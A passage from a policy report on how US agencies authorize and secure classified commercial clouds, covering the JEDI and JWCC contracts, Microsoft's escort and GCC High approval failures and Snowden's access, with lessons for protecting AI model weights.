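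The clearance also depends on who owns and runs the company. Under Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the rulebook for cleared contractors, the government reviews the company for foreign ownership, control or influence. It checks whether a foreign interest has the power to direct the company in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts, even if it has never used that power. The company must disclose its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and sources of income.

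A company with foreign owners can still be approved. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no right to a board seat, a board resolution that excludes the investor from classified matters may be enough. A foreign parent company may have to give its voting rights to American citizens with clearances, who then run the business largely without it. These rules address the risk that a foreign government will act through an owner, which background checks on engineers don't prevent because the pressure would come from above them. Senior managers also need clearances, although the company can formally exclude some executives from access instead.

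A provider's ownership can also change after approval. DISA requires six months' notice of any possible change, so that it can review the authorization and customers have time to move their data out. This restricts the provider's freedom to sell itself. An AI company could put the same notice period in a contract. It could also ask the provider about foreign investors, but it has no counterintelligence agency to check the answers.

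### Approving the building

On military premises, an IL6 service must be in a secure room that meets the Defense Department's standard for open storage. Open storage allows classified material to be kept outside locked safes, which is necessary for a running server. For a provider's own buildings, DCSA decides during the clearance process whether the space is secure enough.

The most tightly held intelligence must be kept in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Intelligence Community Directive 705, issued in 2010, requires every SCIF to meet uniform standards and get an accrediting official's approval before use. The accompanying specifications cover walls, doors, locks, alarms, soundproofing and protection against interception of the faint electronic signals that equipment gives off. They also require a security plan for construction, since a builder could hide a microphone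 or transmitter in a wall. The rules mostly guard against burglars and eavesdroppers. They also prevent the provider from altering the building or admitting people as it pleases, but a cleared technician who is allowed inside can still misuse that access.

A Secret region doesn't have to be a SCIF, so the SCIF rules that the draft SL5 standard draws on go beyond IL6's requirements for buildings.

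For unclassified systems, DISA also describes a cheaper arrangement that it calls "virtually on-premises". The military's machines are in a cage, a room or at least locked cabinets within a commercial data center. They have their own management network, and a token or biometric system logs everyone who enters or leaves. The building's owner watches the outside with cameras and alarms. DISA strongly recommends that the military run its own cameras and motion detectors inside, so that it can see everything that happens there, including what the provider's technicians do. Classified systems may need more, but an AI company could copy this arrangement without government help.

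### One service on its way to approval

Suppose a provider with cleared buildings wants to offer a storage service at IL6, and an Army logistics office wants to use it. The Army has to sponsor the service by applying to DISA. The provider writes a security plan describing how it meets each required control. For example, control PS-3 in the NIST catalog requires an organization to screen people before giving them access, and DISA specifies which investigation is required at IL6. The Army office is responsible for other controls, since the provider can't decide who in the Army should see which file.

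An outside company, known as a third-party assessment organization, then tests the service and writes a report. The assessor needs accreditation from a national body and approval from FedRAMP, but the provider hires it, which gives it a commercial reason to be lenient.

DISA and DCSA check the report together. DISA's own assessors can also review the provider's confidential documents, and they judge the overall risk. DISA's authorizing official, who acts for the department's chief information officer, then decides whether to sign a provisional authorization.

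DISA's authorization is provisional because it leaves the final decision to the customer. DISA called it "an acceptance of risk" in 2016 but changed this to "an acknowledgement of risk" in 2025, which seems to put more responsibility on the customer. For an Army logistics system, for example, the Army's own authorizing official reads the authorization documents, adds an assessment of the system that will run on the service, and signs an authorization to operate for that use. If the official finds a risk unacceptable, the Army office can ask the provider for further safeguards and write them into the contract. The connection to SIPRNet needs a separate approval.

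| Who | What they examine | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessor | The security plan and the service itself | Reports findings, but cannot approve or revoke anything |
| DCSA | The company's ownership, managers, contract and buildings | Grants the facility clearance |
| DISA's assessors, with DCSA at IL6 | The assessor's report and the provider's confidential documents | Advise on the risk |
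| DISA's authorizing official | The report and the advice | Signs or revokes the provisional authorization |
| Customer's authorizing official | The authorization documents and an assessment of the customer's own system | Signs the authorization to operate and decides whether it continues |

The two officials who accept the risk work mainly from documents. Of the people in the table, the outside assessor has the closest contact with the service, but the provider hires the assessor. The customer's official has a strong reason to be careful, because a leak would expose the customer's information. An AI company could give someone the same role, but that person would also have to judge the provider's service from other people's reports.

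The authorization covers a particular service, not the provider's other services or the building by itself. An application that one company runs on another company's cloud inherits the cloud's approved safeguards but still needs its own authorization. The same would apply to an AI developer that offered its model to the military as a service in a hyperscaler's Secret region. If the underlying cloud lost its authorization, the application could lose its own.

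### Keeping and losing the authorization

An approved provider must scan for vulnerabilities every month and have an outside assessment every year. It must deal with high and critical findings within 30 days and moderate ones within 90. It must also give 30 days' notice of significant changes and report an incident within an hour of concluding that one has probably occurred. DISA makes customers responsible for ensuring that the provider monitors users for signs of an insider threat.

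These duties bind the provider directly and address the risk that a system gradually becomes less secure after its assessment. Much of the evidence comes from the provider, though, which owns the logs of how it runs the service. The contract determines how much of those logs the customer sees. At IL6 the government has a more independent check, because the Defense Department may run its own penetration tests (simulated attacks) at any time in coordination with the provider. An AI company would have to negotiate for both access to the logs and the right to test.

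DISA's authorizing official can revoke the authorization if the provider stops meeting the requirements or makes a risky change without approval. A provider that loses authorization and doesn't fix the cause may also be in breach of contract. But DISA calls revocation "an extreme measure" and promises to work with the provider to avoid it. After a revocation, customers would have to move their systems, and DISA tells them to be ready to do so at short notice, either to their own storage or to another provider. The second option requires another approved provider, and at the Top Secret level there was none for much of the decade after 2013.

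## 2019 to 2026, from one supplier to several

Like the CIA, the Defense Department planned to rely on one cloud company. Its Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, which it valued at up to $10 billion, was for a cloud that all its offices could use at every level from unclassified to Top Secret. Rival companies fought the plan for nearly three years before the department canceled it. By the end of 2022, both the department and the CIA had contracts with several hyperscalers, though their stated reasons had little to do with protecting secrets better.

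### The security case for a single cloud

The Defense Department originally argued that one cloud would be safer than several. Federal News Network quotes the contracting officer, Brooks, who wrote that security within one cloud is largely standard and automatic, while managing data between clouds "creates seams that increase security risk". A seam is a point where two clouds with different login systems and settings exchange data, and where an administrator can easily make a mistake. Brooks also expected several contracts to cost more and complicate the work. The department judged the seams between clouds to be a greater risk than relying on a single shared cloud, where one flaw could affect the whole military.

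Oracle protested the Defense Department's JEDI contract in August 2018, before the department had chosen a winner. It argued that a single award would lock the department into "legacy cloud for a decade or more", according to FedScoop's *Oracle's JEDI cloud contract protest denied*. It also argued that competition among several providers would encourage innovation and lower prices. Defense officials replied that nobody had told them a multiple-cloud solution would serve the military better, as C4ISRNET's *GAO shuts down Oracle's JEDI protest, but it's not over yet* reports. Oracle's objections were mostly commercial, and it had an obvious interest in making them.

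The Government Accountability Office (GAO) rejected the protest that November in *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), accepting that the department could choose a single supplier for reasons that included national security. Oracle then sued and lost. According to the appeals court's later opinion in *Oracle Am., Inc. v. United States*, the trial court found it "completely reasonable" to expect higher administrative costs from several awards and accepted that one provider could best secure the data. GAO and the courts were deciding whether the department had acted reasonably, and did not test whether one cloud leaks less than several.

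Microsoft won the Defense Department's JEDI cloud contract in 2019, and Amazon challenged the award. Copp and O'Brien (2022) describe accusations of politicization and a long legal battle. In 2021 a court refused to dismiss Amazon's case, and the department canceled the contract two months later, on July 6, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. Nix and Capaccio (2021) reported that the department planned to divide the work between Microsoft and Amazon instead.

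The department said it canceled JEDI because its needs and the industry had changed. In the Department of Defense's *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract*, John Sherman, then its acting chief information officer, explained that the plan dated from a time when the technology and the department's understanding of it were less mature, and that users now wanted several clouds for their missions. The lawsuit presumably mattered too, given the timing. The department did not mention seams in the announcement, so it abandoned the single-cloud design without publicly answering its own security argument for that design.

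### The contracts that followed

By then the CIA had already moved from one supplier to several. In 2020 it awarded Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), the successor to its 2013 contract with Amazon. Cornillie reports in *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal* that the contract runs for 15 years and that the CIA had told industry it could be worth "tens of billions" of dollars. The agency would not name the winners, but press reports listed Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM, which had lost the 2013 contract to Amazon.

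A CIA spokesman said only that the agency looked forward to the wider capabilities of a "diversified partnership". Cornillie suggests two further reasons: new tools had made it easier to manage several clouds together, and a contract with several winners gives losing bidders less to sue over. Both are plausible, but the CIA has not confirmed either.

The Defense Department took longer. When it canceled JEDI, it believed that only Microsoft and Amazon could meet its requirements, but it promised to check whether other American hyperscalers could. After 17 months of work, it awarded the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) in December 2022 to those two plus Google and Oracle (Lopez, 2022, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*). Sherman emphasized that the contract covered all three classification levels and reached troops in remote places. He also liked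 that offices could buy from the four providers without a reseller.

The four companies have separate contracts that share a $9 billion ceiling. Washington Headquarters Services, the Pentagon agency that awarded them, set a three-year term with two one-year options, so the contracts can run until December 2027. Amazon's contract, *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (Washington Headquarters Services, 2022), has separate order lines for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret services. The Top Secret line can also cover compartmented intelligence and special access programs, which restrict information to named groups of people.

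| Contract | Buyer | Award | Suppliers | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2S | CIA | 2013 | Amazon | Up to $600 million |
| JEDI | Defense Department | 2019, canceled 2021 | Microsoft | Up to $10 billion |
| C2E | CIA | 2020 | Five, according to press reports | Possibly tens of billions over 15 years |
| JWCC | Defense Department | 2022 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Up to $9 billion, shared |
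| JWCC successor, core contract | Defense Department | Bids due October 2026 | Open to US hyperscalers | Up to $21.6 billion over ten years |

Spending has been much lower than the ceiling and uneven among the winners. By September 2026 the department had committed about $1 billion, with 55 percent going to Amazon, 28 percent to Microsoft, and the rest to Google and Oracle, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026). These figures combine all classification levels, but Alee Long, DISA's program manager for JWCC, said that most of the workload was at Impact Levels 5 and 6, as reported in *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* by AFCEA, a defense communications association.

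A company can also win a contract before its services are approved for the higher classification levels. Google won its place in December 2022, but its isolated cloud did not receive Defense Department authorization for Top Secret data until April 2024, or for IL6, the level for Secret data, until May 2025. For much of the contract's life, a military office with Secret data therefore had fewer than four providers to choose from. Long said that the providers had developed environments for the higher levels over time.

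DISA now plans to widen the choice of suppliers again. The core contract in the table will be for hyperscalers and cover everything from unclassified data to compartmented intelligence. The required work includes supply chain checks, encryption and separation between customers, according to the trade journalist Jane Edwards (2026) in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*. A companion contract will admit smaller suppliers, including some that rent out servers. DISA expects to request final bids for it in early 2027 and choose winners that summer or fall.

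### Who runs the machines

Amazon and Microsoft sell space in classified regions that they run themselves. Google also offers a system that an agency can put in its own building. Whether a system is in a supplier's region or an agency's building affects who could steal data from it.

Amazon built its first Secret region under the CIA's contract and then offered it to the military. AWS explained this when DISA approved 15 more of its services at IL6. Members of the intelligence community had evaluated those services first. The Secret cloud is also authorized under Intelligence Community Directive 503, so both intelligence and military agencies can use it. As in the CIA's Top Secret region, cleared Amazon engineers run the machines, and IL6 rules keep the region off the company's corporate network.

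Microsoft similarly operates separate Secret and Top Secret regions for the government, and its Secret service must meet the same IL6 rules. An agency that moves Secret work from Amazon to Microsoft therefore changes which company it trusts but still relies on a provider's staff to run the machines.

Google's system is Google Distributed Cloud (GDC). SiliconANGLE (2024) describes the isolated version as a miniature Google Cloud that organizations install in their private data centers, where it can run without connecting to Google's network or the public web. Google's Leigh Palmer wrote that agencies can "host, control and manage" it. The agency's own staff or a cleared partner can operate it. The contract determines who owns the equipment, but the customer controls the building that houses it.

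Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced approval for Secret and Top Secret work in the intelligence agencies, and for Top Secret work in the Defense Department. Palmer (2025) reported that DISA's later IL6 authorization covered both the main system and a smaller appliance. The approval applies to individual services, which Google Cloud lists in *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*.

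| | Amazon's and Microsoft's classified regions | Google's isolated system |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Sites approved for classified work | The customer's own data center |
| Hardware | The provider's, dedicated to government work | In the customer's custody; ownership depends on the contract |
| Operator | The provider's cleared staff | The customer or a cleared partner |
| Authorization | Secret and Top Secret | Secret and Top Secret |
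| Contact with the provider | No link to its corporate network at IL6; its staff work inside | No network link needed; new software still comes from Google |

Google's design removes the provider's administrators from daily operations, which no DISA rule for a provider-run region does. Someone else must then do their work. An agency that replaces a hyperscaler's engineers with its own contractors gains the power to choose and dismiss these workers, but it does not necessarily reduce the danger from insiders. Snowden, for example, was a contractor's employee with administrator rights at the NSA. The agency's staff also need enough skill to run a complicated system, and a small team may make mistakes that a hyperscaler's specialists would not.

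The customer also still has to trust Google's programmers, as the CIA trusts Amazon's, because new versions of the software come from Google.

Google's arrangement is closer to what an AI company could set up for itself. The company could control the building and the staff while a supplier provided the software. It would lose much of the convenience of renting, though, because it would have to find buildings, power and staff wherever it wanted to run its models. It might also hesitate to buy from Google, which develops competing models.

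### More regions and more kinds of customer

Amazon opened its second Secret region, Secret-West, in October 2025. It has the same two kinds of authorization as the first, and AWS (2025) promised faster responses for users in the western United States. Customers can now keep a backup in another part of the country without using another supplier. The backup protects against a disaster at the first region, but it also puts the copied data within reach of a second site's staff.

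In June 2026 Amazon opened its Secret cloud to companies' own classified systems. Until then, defense contractors had generally built and maintained isolated machines on their own premises. The new service, AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, is for members of the National Industrial Security Program, the government's scheme for companies and institutions cleared to handle classified information. Members include defense contractors, federally funded research centers and some university laboratories.

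The service has a provisional IL6 authorization from DISA, but each customer also needs approval from DCSA. Amazon says it helps customers through the whole process, from getting that approval to connecting a private line from their existing secure facility. A company without such a facility would therefore need to get one first. The service was initially available only in Amazon's eastern Secret region. Northrop Grumman, the first contractor to use it, avoided months of buying and installing hardware.

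The contractors share the region with the military. Dave Levy, who runs Amazon's public sector business, said each contractor gets its "own tenancy" there, MeriTalk reports. A tenancy is one customer's part of a shared service, and the provider's software is usually the main thing separating it from the others. More organizations now depend on that software, and more people have legitimate accounts in the region. On the other hand, some of the systems that move there will come from small contractors with less expertise than Amazon.

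An AI developer with a facility clearance could probably qualify for this service, but only for classified work, which excludes the weights of its commercial models.

Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing across its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions and aims for 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026). Isolated regions would need capacity on that scale to run large models for many users.

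The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons, has also started to use Amazon's cloud for classified work. On June 30, 2026 it announced a cloud environment for Secret/Restricted Data. Restricted Data is a separate legal category for information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material. NNSA (2026) described the environment as the first in the cloud with an enterprise authorization for such data. It is meant to connect the agency's laboratories and factories, which will use it for engineering, simulation and AI research.

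NNSA did not disclose where the machines are, who operates them or what safeguards it added. Its decision shows that officials who guard some of the country's most dangerous technical information now accept a commercial cloud for part of it. The authorization only goes up to Secret, though, and Restricted Data can also be Top Secret.

Until recently, all these suppliers were general-purpose cloud companies. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting AI chips and whose customers include several of the largest AI developers, wants to join them. In July 2026 it announced a collaboration with Leidos, a large defense contractor. CoreWeave would provide the machines, storage and software for training and running models, inside data centers accredited as SCIFs. Leidos would handle security accreditation, cyber operations and dealings with the agencies.

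This is still a plan. CoreWeave (2026) described features as "envisioned" and said the amount of equipment would depend on the government's needs and budgets. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, argues that clearance is the constraint, since CoreWeave already has chips. If the plan succeeds, a company that hosts commercial AI models would gain experience running the same technology in a SCIF. An AI developer could then ask it to use some of the same methods under an ordinary contract.

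Amazon's approval for NATO Restricted information, announced in September 2026, covers the lowest of the alliance's four classification levels, far below what an American Secret region holds. Spain's National Cryptologic Center, an intelligence agency, assessed Amazon's services against NATO's rules for the public cloud, and NATO accepted the result for all its members. Customers can build suitable systems in any of Amazon's 15 regions in NATO countries, but they still need national accreditation for them (Stanciuc, 2026, *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work*).

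These are ordinary commercial regions, so the approval provides no evidence about air gaps. It may still be a useful precedent for AI companies, whose models also run in ordinary regions. One government's experts examined a commercial service, and other governments agreed to rely on their work. A group of AI companies could similarly pay for a shared assessment of their hosts, if the hosts allowed it.

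### Whether several suppliers make a secret safer

Having several suppliers reduces some risks, because a customer can move to an approved alternative if one supplier has a long outage, raises its prices or loses its authorization. The threat of moving may also make a supplier more willing to accept inspections. But using more suppliers can increase the risk of theft, because it can mean more copies of a secret and a thief needs only one.

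Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 1 percent chance per year of having its stored files copied by a thief, and that these chances are independent. If *n* hosts store the same file and *p* is the chance of theft from each, the chance of theft from at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With four hosts, this is about 3.9 percent per year, almost four times the risk with one.

If an agency instead divides its secrets equally among the four hosts without duplicating any, the chance of some theft is still 3.9 percent, but a single theft exposes only a quarter of the material. The average share stolen per year remains 1 percent, and losing everything at once becomes extremely unlikely. This is a good reason for a government with thousands of separate databases to use several suppliers, as long as it doesn't copy everything to all of them.

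Model weights are harder to divide among clouds than an agency's files. An AI company that rents from four clouds to get enough chips has to put a complete copy of the weights on each one. It could limit the damage from a breach by keeping different models on different clouds, but customers generally want the best model, so it will need to run that one on all four.

Real hosts are not independent, because they buy chips and network equipment from some of the same manufacturers and use some of the same open-source software. A flaw in a shared component could expose all of them at once, which would remove much of the benefit of dividing the secrets. But the hosts have separate employees and control planes, so bribing an administrator at Microsoft does not give a thief access to Amazon's region.

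Brooks's worry about seams also remains. DISA's plans for the new core contract include secure data transfer, standard formats for moving data, and central tools for setting security policies and creating accounts across clouds. These should reduce the mistakes that administrators make when each cloud has its own rules. But someone who took over the central tools could create accounts in several clouds, which would recreate part of the single point of failure that the military hoped to avoid. The risk depends heavily on the design, particularly on whether each classification level has its own copy of the tools.

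Seams between clouds are probably a smaller problem for weights than for military data. Analysts in different agencies exchange files constantly, while an AI company needs to send each finished version of a model to a host only once. It can encrypt the file, limit the transfer to a short period and require two people to approve it. The weights are in greater danger afterward, during the months when each host has them decrypted in memory.

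Competition among suppliers may also be weaker than the contracts imply. In June 2026 Amazon offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030 for moving qualifying systems onto its cloud. The credits save the agencies money, but each system they move becomes harder to move elsewhere, especially if it relies on services only Amazon sells. Portable formats make the data easier to move but help less with the software built around it.

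An AI company could gain some of the bargaining power of having a second host, with less exposure, by assessing that host, agreeing on security terms and testing the installation with a model of little value. It would send the important weights only if it had to leave the first host. DISA similarly advises its own customers to be ready to move at short notice. The shortage of AI chips makes this arrangement difficult, because a host is unlikely to keep thousands of them idle for a customer who may never come, and a developer that pays for them will want to use them.

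## 2025 and 2026, failures in government cloud assurance

Officials who approve a cloud service work mainly from documents that the provider writes and tests that the provider pays for. In 2025 and 2026 the American newsroom ProPublica reported two cases in which officials approved Microsoft services without knowing important facts about them. Both cases concern sensitive unclassified systems, but classified regions go through much of the same approval process.

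Clearances and isolated networks have also failed. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both took secrets from classified government systems, though neither case was a breach by a cloud provider.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The Defense Department allows only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents to handle data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which include material that directly supports military operations. Microsoft maintains its cloud with engineers in many countries, including China and India. When the company was first seeking this business, defense officials asked who would be working "behind the curtain" and suggested that it hire US citizens to maintain the government's cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, told ProPublica that the extra labor would have made the cloud too expensive. Microsoft instead took what Crowley described as "the path of least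 resistance" and paid people with clearances, whom it called digital escorts, to supervise its foreign engineers.

If a firewall in the military's cloud needs an update, for example, an engineer in China files a ticket to take the job, and an escort in the United States picks it up. Over Microsoft Teams, the engineer briefly describes the work and sends the commands, which the escort copies and pastes into the government's system. Microsoft could therefore state that its global staff had "no direct access" to customers' data or systems. That was accurate in the narrow sense that the escort entered the commands, but the engineer chose them.

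Most escorts could not judge what they were typing. The staffing company Insight Global employed about 50 of them, who handled hundreds of requests a month from engineers in China. A January 2025 advertisement for the job offered pay from $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but listed specific technical skills only as preferred. One escort told ProPublica that the team had to trust that the engineers meant no harm, because "we really can't tell". Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that an engineer could give a harmful script an innocent name such as "fix_servers.sh" and the escort would not know what it did.

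Erickson still thought the arrangement was reasonable. He said the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that an escort provided "a recording and a witness". Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the idea, cited audit logs and the escorts' training, and called the remaining risk minimal. Insight Global said it checks candidates' technical abilities and trains them.

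An attentive escort can do part of the job without much expertise. Erickson described the main task as making sure that engineers didn't see passwords or customers' data. But recognizing malicious code requires roughly the same knowledge as writing it. NIST's guidance on escorts, which covers maintenance workers visiting a restricted office, therefore calls for escorts who are technically qualified as well as cleared. Logs help only if somebody competent reads them in time. The escort who spoke to ProPublica expected that someone would eventually catch a malicious update, but didn't know whether that would happen before it did damage.

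A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed the plan before it began, and a project manager involved in hiring the first escorts doubted that the low pay would attract people with the "right eyes" for the work. Microsoft went ahead and used escorts for nearly a decade. According to ProPublica, it also used engineers in China under a similar arrangement for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. There is no public evidence that any of these engineers stole data or sabotaged a system.

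Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thought the arrangement sounded bad but was normal for the industry. In *Another Supply Chain Vulnerability*, Schneier (2025) wrote that making anything US-only is "hard, and often infeasible". Statements from Microsoft's competitors suggest it is at least possible for government clouds. Google told ProPublica that its sensitive government systems have fully trained staff who meet the rules on location, citizenship and clearance. Amazon and Oracle said only that they don't use staff in China for federal work. These are the providers' own descriptions, and Amazon's and Oracle's answers don't rule out help from staff in other foreign countries.

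### What Microsoft told the Pentagon

Microsoft's main defense was that the government had approved the arrangement. It said it had described escorts in its system security plan. ProPublica obtained the 125-page plan that Microsoft submitted to DISA, dated February 28, 2025. The passage on escorts comes about two-thirds of the way through.

In that passage, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator escorts "non-screened personnel" whenever they request access. Those personnel included foreigners working abroad, but Microsoft did not mention foreign engineers or its operations in China anywhere in the plan. It also left out that an escort could be a staffing company's employee. DISA reviewed and accepted the plan.

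Microsoft had therefore disclosed the escorts but not the main reason for having them. An official could easily have read "non-screened" to mean an American technician whose background check was still under way. When ProPublica first asked about the practice, a DISA press officer contacted more than three dozen colleagues and found nobody who knew of it. John Sherman, the Defense Department's chief information officer in the Biden administration, hadn't heard of it either. He blamed Microsoft, but also called the episode a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor". DISA could have asked who the unscreened people were and where they worked.

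After learning more, DISA gave much the same defense as Microsoft. ProPublica quotes the agency's statement that escorted experts have no "direct, hands-on access" and only offer recommendations to the administrators who do the work. But administrators who can't evaluate a recommendation have little choice except to follow it.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department work within days of the first report. In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department had sent the company a letter of concern documenting a "breach of trust". This was a fairly mild penalty; according to ProPublica, such a letter ranks below a cure notice, which can lead the government to end a contract. Hegseth also ordered an outside audit and an investigation into whether the engineers had put anything harmful in the code. In July 2026 ProPublica reported that the Pentagon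 still would not say whether the investigation had found anything.

The department kept escorting but tightened its rules later in 2025. ProPublica summarizes the changes to DISA's security guide:

- Foreign staff who work on the department's cloud must come from "non-adversarial countries".
- Escorts must be technically qualified in the code or system to which they are giving access.
- Providers must keep logs that identify the escort and the person under escort, with their country of origin, along with the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

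President Trump later signed a law that bars people based in China and other adversarial countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems. The law is looser than Hegseth's first reaction, that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain those systems.

An AI company could ask its host for the same things, but the contract would need to cover everyone who directs work on the machines holding its weights, wherever they are. If the host promised only that access to those machines is limited to screened staff, the company would not know who writes the commands that those staff enter.

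### The approval of GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's office software, including email and Teams, for sensitive government information. The Justice Department began using it in early 2020, after an outside assessor and the department's own staff reviewed it. In April 2020, GCC High went to FedRAMP, the government-wide assessment program. Federal agencies could adopt it during FedRAMP's review, and several did.

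According to ProPublica's later investigation, FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams of every service in GCC High. These diagrams show how data moves from server to server and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. Reviewers need this information because an intruder or insider could read the data wherever it is unencrypted. Microsoft said that diagramming every service was too difficult, and the reviewers agreed to start with its email service, Exchange Online.

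Months later Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where encryption and decryption happened. FedRAMP supplied a template showing the level of detail it wanted but never received diagrams that detailed. One former reviewer said the reviewers "never got past Exchange."

Microsoft blames FedRAMP for much of this. John Bergin, who represented the company in the talks, said something was always missing because there was no standard for the drawings. A spokesperson said Microsoft had found other ways to share the information. But members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of detail. Two people who had helped build Microsoft's government services offered another explanation, that the company's own engineers had struggled to map its products. People familiar with the technology attributed this to decades-old code underneath. If these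 accounts are right, Microsoft itself may not have fully known where the data was exposed.

In October 2023 FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, and he told the company that it would have to start again if it still wanted approval. Microsoft asked the Justice Department for support. At a meeting that December, Melinda Rogers, the department's chief information officer, sided with the company and criticized FedRAMP's work. She had approved GCC High for the department herself, and would have been responsible for that decision if hackers had broken in. Microsoft hired her in 2025 and says the hiring was unrelated to the approval.

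FedRAMP's next director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. The team finished reviewing only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems there, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says it never received this feedback.

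FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. Federal agencies were already using the product, and defense contractors such as Boeing had bought it. FedRAMP's reviewers wrote that refusing would affect those agencies, and judged approval with continued oversight to be a "better value". FedRAMP attached a report that described the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and told agencies to review the material carefully.

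Agencies were allowed to adopt GCC High during the review, which made it steadily harder for FedRAMP to refuse approval. By the end, FedRAMP was weighing uncertain security problems against the certain disruption of moving several departments to another product. Its reviewers may have been right that approval with conditions was the best remaining choice, but the approval did not mean that they had found the product secure.

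The Justice Department soon learned that Microsoft had used engineers in China for GCC High, one of the risks that FedRAMP had not uncovered. The department's own rules barred foreigners from helping to maintain its systems without a waiver. A Justice employee said that officials found out about the engineers from ProPublica. Microsoft concedes that its written plan for the department didn't mention foreign engineers, but says it told officials about them before 2020.

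FedRAMP has since shrunk to about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million. The General Services Administration, which houses it, now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". FedRAMP instead gives agencies the information to decide for themselves, but many agencies lack the staff to do that well.

### Who pays the assessors

Cloud providers pay the outside companies that test their services for FedRAMP and the Defense Department. A former official at the General Services Administration compared this to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. The agency says the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

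Coalfire was the first company to assess GCC High, and Kratos later took over as assessor. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both companies privately admitted in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence when they were unwilling to raise them with their clients or put them in official reports. Kratos still recommended GCC High.

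Kratos rejects this account. It says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, that Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams, and that its talks with FedRAMP were ordinary cooperation. It also denies a former Microsoft employee's claim that the company was paying for the outcome it wanted. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which could have led to the loss of its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with that decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

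FedRAMP would have had little need for a confidential channel if it had trusted the official reports to contain everything the assessors knew, whichever account of Kratos is right. An AI company could avoid part of this problem if it, rather than its host, hired and paid the assessor. Coalfire and Kratos also reportedly had trouble getting information from Microsoft, so the company would also need a contract that obliges the host to answer the assessor's questions, preferably signed before it moves its weights there.

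The government can also prosecute people who mislead it. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against a former employee of the consulting company Accenture. Prosecutors say she misled agencies about the security of the company's cloud platform, hid problems from assessors and told others to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty.

### What carries over to classified regions

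A provider seeking approval at Impact Level 6 also writes its own security plan and hires its own assessor. Officials could misread a vague phrase in that plan as easily as DISA did in 2025. They might be less likely to discover the mistake later, since fewer people may read the documents and a journalist would have more trouble getting a copy. The government has a stronger check at this level because it can run its own simulated attacks on the service, but these are better at finding technical flaws than at revealing who advises the operators.

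Dependence is probably at least as serious for classified work, because agencies have fewer approved suppliers. An AI company could end up in the Justice Department's position if it moved its models to a host before it finished reviewing that host. Because AI chips are scarce, the company might have nowhere else to run the models.

The escort arrangement may not carry over to classified regions. IL6 requires US citizens throughout and a closed management network, so an escort could not use that network for a Teams call with an engineer in China. DISA has said the department uses escorts only "in select unclassified environments", according to Fox News. The cleared engineers who run Amazon's isolated regions probably also understand far more of what they install than an escort hired mainly for having a clearance.

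A milder version of the problem remains because those engineers install software that uncleared colleagues wrote elsewhere. When a service they don't know well breaks, they may have to rely on advice from the people who built it. Isolation limits what a bad command can do.

Commercial AI models run in ordinary cloud regions, where no government rule limits who may maintain the machines. In that respect, their weights are less protected than the Pentagon's unclassified data was, unless the AI company negotiates stricter terms.

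### What Snowden could reach

Snowden's case shows how much someone can take from an isolated network. The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). The committee did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, and a critic writing for Common Dreams (2016) called its summary one-sided. Much of that dispute concerns his motives and the damage he did. The account of his access is less disputed, and some of it reflects worse on the agencies than on him.

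Snowden worked for Dell as a systems administrator at the NSA's site in Hawaii. In July 2012 he began downloading documents in bulk from two classified networks, one belonging to the NSA and the other shared by the intelligence agencies. By the time he left in May 2013 he had removed about 1.5 million of them.

He needed no advanced skills to gather the files. He used two ordinary download tools that the NSA made available to administrators, sometimes with simple scripts that listed the pages to fetch. He then used his administrator's rights to search colleagues' personal network drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials. He also requested a type of desktop computer that the committee says opened a loophole in the NSA's controls, though redactions hide the details. When he changed jobs in 2013, his new desk had no such machine, so he drove twenty minutes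 back to his old building after hours to copy more.

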